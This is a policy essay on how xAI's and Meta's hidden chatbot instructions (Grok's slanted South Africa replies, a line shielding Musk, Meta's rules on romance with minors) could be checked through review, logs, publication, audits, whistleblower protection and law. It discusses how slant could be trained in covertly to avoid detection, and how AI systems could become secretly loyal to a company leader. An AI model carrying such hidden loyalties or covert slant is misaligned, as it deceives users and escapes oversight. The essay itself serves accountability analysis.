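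### If someone had aimed the May instruction better

If the May instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the baseball fans would have gotten only their statistics. Plenty of people would still have received the slanted answers, since Musk's video of the crosses and the arrival of the refugees had made the subject popular that week. But an answer about farm murders wouldn't have seemed strange to someone who had asked about them. Users who disliked the answer would have called Grok biased, as people on all sides already did.

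A careful observer might have noticed that Grok had contradicted Musk about the crosses the day before. But one reversal wouldn't have proved much, and nobody would have had a set of earlier answers for a proper comparison.

Users could still have read the instruction in the prompt. The February line was also narrow, covering one accusation against two men, and users found it within a week of Grok 3's release. That is the best reason to think a narrower instruction would have come out too. However, people constantly test what Grok will say about Musk, and far fewer test what it says about South African farms. The wording would also have mattered. If Tufekci's text is right, the instruction was to "accept the narrative" of white genocide as real, which made its purpose obvious. An instruction to take white farmers' fears seriously would have looked like an attempt at balance.

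xAI began publishing Grok's prompts because the South Africa replies in May had embarrassed it. If the instruction behind those replies had been better aimed, the company might never have opened the repository. Outsiders would then have learned much less about the later changes, because the New York Times would have had no dated prompts to test and Willison couldn't have checked whether the text xAI blamed in July was missing from the published history.

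If xAI had instead trained the same slant into the model, users would have had no added sentence to extract. Annotators might have written several hundred sample answers that treat the farm murders as racially motivated, and the finished model would have given similar answers when the subject came up. AI Futures Project argues that a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion would use training, because it allows more subtlety and gets around any requirement to publish prompts.

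Researchers could detect such a slant by comparing the old and new models, but they would probably need a leak to show that anyone had intended it.

Training normally involves many people, which makes a leak more likely. But each annotator sees only a small share of the examples and may take the slant for a house style. AI can also write many of the examples. AI Futures Project describes researchers and AI systems turning a company's written values into thousands of questions and answers. As AI systems take over more of this work, fewer people will be in a position to object or call a reporter.

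Musk has been fairly open about wanting to change Grok through training. In the post Maginative reproduces, he added that xAI's next foundation model, V7, "should be much better". From an announcement like that, the public learns that a change is coming but not what annotators will be told to do on any subject.

Platformer predicted in May 2025 that such interventions would become subtler, more relevant and more personalized. Personalized ones would be especially hard to detect, because two users who got different answers about South Africa wouldn't know whether someone had changed the rules or the chatbot had adapted to each of them.

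### A lone employee, or a few people in charge

One common lesson from these episodes is that a single employee can change what a chatbot tells millions of people, which is plainly possible technically. After the May edit, heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI hadn't explained how someone without authorization could have such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first.

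The evidence that an employee acted alone is weaker. It consists of Babuschkin's posts in February and, for the May change, xAI's statement that someone had circumvented its review. Both accounts may be true, but they were convenient for the company because they kept the blame away from its leaders. Focusing only on the risk from junior staff would suggest giving managers tighter control over the prompt, which wouldn't help if a manager wanted the bad edit.

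The other lesson is that few people have legitimate authority over a chatbot, and nobody outside the company has to agree to what they do. The evidence for this lesson is better. Musk announced the overnight fix himself, and Meta confirmed that its standards were authentic. The New Mexico messages, though secondhand, are consistent with earlier reports that Zuckerberg wanted looser limits. Meta had more approvers than xAI is known to have had for any of its changes, but they all worked for a company that Zuckerberg controls, so even ten approvals of a permissive rule wouldn't have been ten independent judgments.

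One objection is that publishing has always worked this way. A newspaper's owner can order an editorial without consulting anyone outside the paper. The writer Max Read, whom Platformer quotes, argues that an AI people know how to control deserves the same suspicion as "any newspaper or cable channel".

That's reasonable advice for users, but it's harder to follow with a chatbot. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same editorial, and critics can quote it. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, usually in private, under instructions the user can't see. Neumann and colleagues warn that people may mistake the effect of a prompt for a fixed trait of the model, in which case they won't suspect an editor.

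Companies do face some outside checks. Users can leave, attorneys general can sue, and a New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to keep its bots from having romantic conversations with children in the state. But all of these work after the fact, and the order against Meta came two and a half years after its own head of child safety policy had objected.

Some writers on AI worry about the same arrangement on a much larger scale. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson and colleagues treat AI systems secretly loyal to an institution's leader as a major risk. AI Futures Project, which runs war games about the control of future AI systems, says some of the crises in them depend on a sentence in the model's written rules. That sentence might tell the model to "always follow orders from your parent company's CEO", or to follow the company only when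 a decision has gone through normal procedures and is legal and ethical.

Nothing that happened at xAI or Meta in 2025 was close to a coup, and Grok was hardly loyal to Musk, since it kept contradicting him for much of the year. The February line is relevant because it was a hidden instruction that protected xAI's owner, and because xAI said he hadn't asked for it. One employee made the edit, but if Zvi Mowshowitz is right that the employee guessed what Musk would want, Musk's power over the company shaped its content.

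### Whether quick reversals show that scrutiny works

In a February post that Nolan quotes, Babuschkin argued that the system was working, since users had found a bad line and xAI had removed it. The later episodes partly support him, since the South Africa replies and the antisemitic ones both stopped within a day. Exposure may also have discouraged other edits, though nobody can count those. Read thought Musk's attempts to manipulate Grok could backfire, because a chatbot is less persuasive once people have seen its owner adjusting it.

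A change that nobody notices won't be reversed, and even a quick reversal can come late because @grok posts so many replies. At the rate Mei and colleagues measured in August, it would have posted more than 400,000 in the 16 hours after the July update, though most were presumably harmless.

xAI was also happy to disown every change it reversed quickly. Publicity had less effect on changes that the people in charge wanted. xAI restored a version of the permission for politically incorrect claims within days of deleting it. Meta kept the passages allowing romance with children through months of criticism of its bots, until Reuters asked about the document itself.

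## Checks proposed and adopted for changes to chatbot rules

Critics, companies and lawmakers have proposed six main checks on changes like those at xAI and Meta. A few could stop a bad edit before it reaches users, while the rest would mostly help people discover it afterward.

### A second approver and a tamper-evident log

After Grok's replies about South Africa, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the chatbot's prompt without review. A strict version of this check would enforce the rule in software, blocking any prompt from going live until a second person had approved it. Senior staff would not be able to override the block.

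The software also records every change in a log. Anyone with enough access can edit an ordinary log, but a tamper-evident log makes such edits visible. For each entry, a program computes a fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if the entry changes at all, and copies it into the next entry. If entry 41 has the fingerprint 7c2e (real ones are much longer), entry 42 contains 7c2e. If an engineer later deletes a name from entry 41, its fingerprint changes to, say, b90d, which no longer matches the copy in entry 42. To hide the deletion, the engineer would have to rewrite entry 42 and every entry after it. Git, the program behind GitHub's version histories, links commits this way. Someone who controls the whole log can still rewrite it from the altered entry onward, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint.

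Babuschkin's posts suggest that nobody but its writer had looked at the February line about sources. If so, this check would probably have stopped it. If reviewers saw the line and missed the problem, as other reports say, the check would only have given xAI a record of who they were. The May instruction is a better case for the check. If the text Grok gave Tufekci was accurate, Grok was supposed to give a view on white genocide "even if the query is unrelated", and almost any colleague who read that would have asked what it was for.

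The July update may only have switched on instructions that were already in xAI's code, so reviewers would have needed to see the full instructions the code assembled. Before each release, a program could assemble the instructions for a few sample threads with both the old and new code, then show the reviewer the differences. On July 7, this comparison would have shown 11 new instructions, including the one about not being afraid to offend people.

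Meta already required approvals from three departments, and they didn't keep the passages on children out of its rules. A good log wouldn't have changed the rule either, but it would have been useful to Senator Markey because it would have shown who approved those passages and whether the sample conversation with an eight-year-old was in the text at the time.

The check takes a few minutes of a colleague's time per edit, and longer at night. xAI hasn't shown outsiders how its strengthened review works.

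### Publishing the system prompt

The best-known argument for publishing prompts is *Make The Prompt Public*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in response to the South Africa replies. It calls the prompt the easiest place for an employee to bias a model, and argues that if the prompt is public, "they can't do this without everyone knowing". The essay asks companies to publish voluntarily and governments to consider requiring it. It suggests that even countries with little AI industry could achieve this, because a rule in any large market would force companies to be open everywhere. That seems optimistic, since a company could publish only the version it uses in that country.

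Users could already read the line added to Grok's prompt in February, so publishing the prompts would only have shown when it was added and what the prompt said before. Publication might not have revealed the May edit at all, because xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand and the person who made the unauthorized change at 3:15 a.m. would have had no reason to upload it. Publishing Meta's prompts would not have revealed its rules on children, which were in its content standards.

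One objection to publishing prompts is that it helps people get around the safeguards, but those people can often extract a prompt anyway, as users did with Grok in February, so secrecy mostly keeps it from everyone else. Some material is too dangerous to publish, such as a list of little-known bomb-making techniques that the model must never mention. The AI Futures Project would let companies redact such passages if they explain why, ideally with outside experts confirming that the redacted text contains nothing else.

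California already has a similar rule for other documents. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish safety documents but lets them remove trade secrets and security details. Developers who remove anything must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reasons for removing it allow, and keep the full text for five years. A law on prompts could use almost the same wording.

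The other objection is that a good prompt takes work to write and competitors could copy it. xAI evidently doesn't mind much. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's repository has an open license, the GNU Affero General Public License, so anyone may reuse the text. Anthropic has published Claude's prompts since August 2024 but leaves out the tool descriptions, which may be the part competitors most want.

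### Publishing whatever is live

Willison proposed updating xAI's repository automatically. The program that sends a prompt to the live bot would also send it to GitHub, so nobody would have to remember or agree to publish it. He called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job".

If the May instruction was in the prompt file, this check would have made it public at about 3:15 a.m. Whoever wrote it might have reconsidered. Even if they hadn't, the first user to get a paragraph about South Africa in reply to a baseball question could have found the cause in minutes, and xAI could not have withheld the wording.

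The July instructions are harder to disclose, because code added them outside the system prompt. A company can't publish everything the model receives, since this includes users' posts and, in private chats, their personal information. It could publish its templates and every fixed sentence its code can insert, including those that are switched off. If xAI had done this, anyone reading the repository in June 2025 would have seen the 11 unused instructions, and someone might have asked why the company was keeping them.

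Outsiders would still need a way to check that the published text is what the bot receives. The statistical test that two Columbia researchers tried on Grok's prompt could help. A researcher would give the published text to the same model and compare its answers with the live bot's. A large difference would suggest a hidden instruction, though it could also come from a change to the model or from the thread the bot was reading.

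Automatic publication has drawbacks. Attackers would immediately see any line written to block them, and a line about an unreleased feature would reveal it. Companies also test different prompts on small groups of users, so there may be dozens of live versions. Briefly delaying the publication of security fixes would deal with the first problem. xAI can publish quickly when it wants to. Willison (2025) linked to the exact lines on the day the company announced its fix for Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

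### Publishing the rulebook

A company can also publish the document that guides training, often called a model spec. The AI Futures Project describes it as a written statement of the values the company wants its AI to have. In 2025 the project wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had "more or less publicly released" their specs. It found the specs pretty boring, which it considers the best possible outcome, with a lot of detail about what a model may say about bombs.

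In the versions of its Model Spec published in 2025, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users toward an agenda, which the February line about Musk and Trump would have violated. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Neither document guarantees how a model will behave, but users and reporters can hold each company to the rules it published.

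This check would have made the most difference at Meta. If the company had expected parents to read its content standards, its lawyers would very likely have removed the love scene with a high school student. Meta deleted the passages on children within two weeks of a reporter asking about them, so it evidently couldn't defend them in public.

Publishing the rules would have helped only if the published text included the sample answers that raters used to interpret the policy, because the trouble was in those answers. Meta says its policies already prohibited content that sexualizes children, and a short public statement of principles would have repeated that prohibition. A company could publish a good spec and still give contractors a much looser guide.

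If a company published the examples, critics would quote the worst line of a 200-page document out of context. The company might respond by writing vaguer rules, which would be less useful to the contractors who apply them.

### Outside audits

An auditor from another firm can read prompts, logs and standards that the company won't publish. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and the annual audits begin in 2028. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent and experienced, have access to all necessary materials, and respect the company's confidentiality.

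An auditor with that kind of access could have read Meta's standards well before Reuters did. Unlike the three departments that approved them, an outside firm wouldn't have worked under managers who said the chief executive found the bots boring. But the developer hires the auditor, so the firm would still have had a reason to please Meta. The draft "Great American AI Act", a federal bill described by DLA Piper, would have the government license and oversee the auditing organizations. Virginia has passed a law requiring officials to study a similar system.

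A yearly audit is too slow to stop an edit that lasts a few hours. But an auditor with the approval records could probably find out in a day whether the May edit was unauthorized, as xAI says, without naming the employee.

The Illinois audits may not cover chatbot rules. They test whether a developer complies with the act, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois largely followed the California and New York laws, which concern catastrophes. A company whose chatbot flirted with teenagers could therefore pass. An audit of chatbot rules would need a wider scope, which would mean higher fees, more staff time and more confidential material shared with outsiders.

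### Protecting staff who report

Senior staff at Meta objected in writing to romantic chatbots long before the public heard about them. An employee in that position can complain to a manager, resign or talk to a reporter, but talking to a reporter may end their career. Legal protection makes it safer for employees to report concerns, ideally to someone with the power to act on them.

SB 53 has some well-designed protections for employees who report problems. The largest developers must let certain employees report anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation. Officers and directors normally see these reports every quarter, but the company can withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee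 anyway.

However, the California law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reason to believe that the company has violated that law or poses a serious danger because of a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who noticed the February line protecting Musk wouldn't qualify, and a child safety manager at Meta who reported the passages on romance probably wouldn't either. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and shielding the owner from criticism isn't obviously illegal.

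Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after xAI fired Devin Kim. If the law had been in force, it could have covered his alleged warning that Grok might help someone make anthrax, but probably not his report on racial bias.

The AI Futures Project wants whistleblower laws to back up published specs, and mentions a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley. In its example, a company publishes a spec that requires the AI to obey the law but secretly trains it to follow the chief executive's personal orders. A team member reports this and collects a reward. Employees can be wrong or have grievances, so someone has to investigate each report, and the company's internal arguments become less private. These drawbacks seem modest compared with waiting for a lawsuit to uncover the company's emails.

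### When the owner gives the order

If Musk tells one engineer to add a line to Grok's prompt and another to approve it, both approvals are genuine and the log is accurate. The check still helps a little because two people know about the order, either of them might object or tell others about it, and a court could later demand the log entry.

An owner can also have automatic publication switched off. Outsiders might notice that the repository was no longer being updated while the bot's answers kept changing, and the company would then have to explain itself or lie. The AI Futures Project thinks most companies would avoid lying, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. It suggests a company caught with a secret spec could be charged with securities fraud.

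The threat of prosecution is credible for a secret order to obey the chief executive in everything. It's much weaker for a sentence about South African farms, because prosecutors would have to show that investors cared about it. The response in July 2025 isn't very encouraging either. Willison and Gruber complained that the text xAI blamed had never been in its repository, but the letters from Congress were about Grok's antisemitism.

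These checks don't deter an owner who doesn't mind the public knowing about a change. Musk announced the overnight change to Grok's answer about Western civilization in a public post. Publishing the prompt would have helped people measure the effect, as it helped The New York Times with other edits that week, but it wouldn't have deterred him.

Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar. Staff who wanted limits on romantic bots objected but couldn't overrule him. An outside auditor could have reported the standards to a regulator, and a published rulebook would have let parents and attorneys general complain years earlier. Someone outside the company would have needed legal authority over Meta to forbid the rule.

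### What the law requires

Several laws and official rules now cover AI developers, but most were written to address much larger dangers than a change to a sentence in a prompt.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whether it reaches a one-line prompt edit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Almost never |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | In force | Only if the edit defeats a required safeguard |
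| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Almost never |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Applies to companies that signed it | The prompt goes into a report, but later edits may not |
| US order on neutrality in federal purchases | In force, with guidance that expires in December 2027 unless renewed | Possibly, in versions sold to federal agencies |

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers matters such as languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, but doesn't have to include the system prompt. The largest developers also describe in their own published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and they are unlikely to choose a definition that covers one sentence added to a system prompt.

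The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. One such incident is an unauthorized change to "the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. xAI said the May edit was unauthorized, but it changed the prompt rather than the weights and injured nobody. So even if the law had been in force and xAI's account was true, the company wouldn't have had to report the edit.

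SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to take "reasonable measures" to keep the bots from showing sexually explicit images to users the operator knows are minors, or telling those users to engage in sexually explicit conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue. An edit that removed those safeguards could therefore break the law, although nobody has to approve or disclose the edit. It's less clear that SB 243 would have prohibited Meta's old rule. The love scenes the rule allowed stopped before any sexual act, so a bot could have followed it without telling a minor to do anything explicit.

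New York's RAISE Act is now very close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines an incident as California's does but gives companies 72 hours to report one. It also requires large developers to file a statement listing everyone who owns at least 5% of the company if it is private, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes but owns well under half of the company, so he might not be listed.

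The EU code of practice comes closest to a general rule on prompts. It asks companies to give the EU's AI Office, but not the public, a report on each of their most powerful models. The report must explain how the company intends the model to behave, including which principles it should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. The passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute also requires "providing the system prompt". That passage doesn't mention later edits, so a company could submit an unobjectionable prompt at release and change it the next day. Signing the code is voluntary. In July 2025 xAI agreed to sign the chapter that contains this measure, while Meta refused to sign any of the code.

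The American rule that deals most directly with slanted prompts is the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which covers government purchases. Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, two weeks after the MechaHitler replies, though its examples of bias all come from the opposite political direction. Under it, developers who sell language models to federal agencies "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them. Vendors may meet the second condition by disclosing the system prompt.

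Under this rule, the February line would have been a problem in a government version of Grok because it was hidden. The July instruction to assume that the media are biased might have been acceptable because it was published. The order is therefore partly a disclosure rule, which is a sensible way to handle political bias when people disagree about what neutral means.

The guidance is weaker than the order suggests. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, help materials for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. System prompts are on a second, optional list for agencies that want more information. The guidance also suggests that agencies consider asking for updated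 disclosures when a vendor adds new features, but rewording a sentence in a system prompt would hardly count as a new feature.

The guidance also doesn't apply to national security systems, so part of the Pentagon's work with xAI may be exempt. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. An agency can cancel the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation, but the guidance doesn't cover the versions of Grok that the public uses, where the known edits took effect.

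Congress may replace the state laws before they have had much effect. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also want to override them, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models. A duty of care could conceivably cover a reckless prompt edit, depending on the final text's definition of harm.

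### The case for quick, lightly reviewed edits

Most prompt edits are routine. Platformer reports that Drew Breunig called the short additions he found in Claude's prompt "hotfixes", a programmer's word for small repairs to a product already in use. Someone notices that the model gets a fact wrong or misuses a tool, and an engineer adds a sentence to the prompt. It would be unreasonable to require a committee to approve each of these edits.

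Some of these edits also prevent harm. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery was a late-night change to the prompt. xAI also changed Grok's prompt to stop it from saying who deserved to die. During a two-hour wait for approval, @grok would post about 52,000 more replies under the faulty instructions, at the rate Mei and colleagues measured in August 2025.

Hurried edits can themselves need correction. In a hurried edit in July 2025, xAI told Grok 4 to distrust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Willison noted that xAI later added the words "even when asked". A long review might have caught the omission, or it might only have delayed the same wording by a week, since engineers learn things from live use that they wouldn't have thought of in a meeting.

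This is a good argument against heavy review but a much weaker argument for having no review. A colleague can read one sentence in a minute, and companies that serve millions of people already keep engineers on call at night. The 52,000 replies are also a reason for review, because a bad edit that nobody checks reaches just as many people. The May instruction was probably a hurried fix, and it was worse than whatever problem it was meant to solve.

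The burden of review also depends on how often a company edits its prompts. By November 2025, Anthropic had logged three updates each to the published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which had both come out that May, according to the Future of Life Institute. Even a fairly careful review would be manageable at that pace, although Anthropic presumably changes its unpublished tool instructions as well. xAI edited its published prompts several times in one week that July, when extra review would have slowed it down most but was also most needed.

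Publishing changes avoids much of this conflict because it doesn't delay them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related argument that state AI laws should start by requiring transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company could let one engineer make an urgent prompt fix, publish it automatically and have a second person review it the next morning. It could require approval before edits about politics, children or the company's own leaders take effect, since mistakes there do more damage and an engineer may have reasons to please their boss.

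Such a system would also need a way to undo a change quickly. Restoring the previous prompt seems safe enough to allow without approval, because somebody has already reviewed the text and it has already been in public use. But xAI blamed old instructions for the MechaHitler replies, so staff have to know exactly which text they are restoring and whether it still suits the current model.
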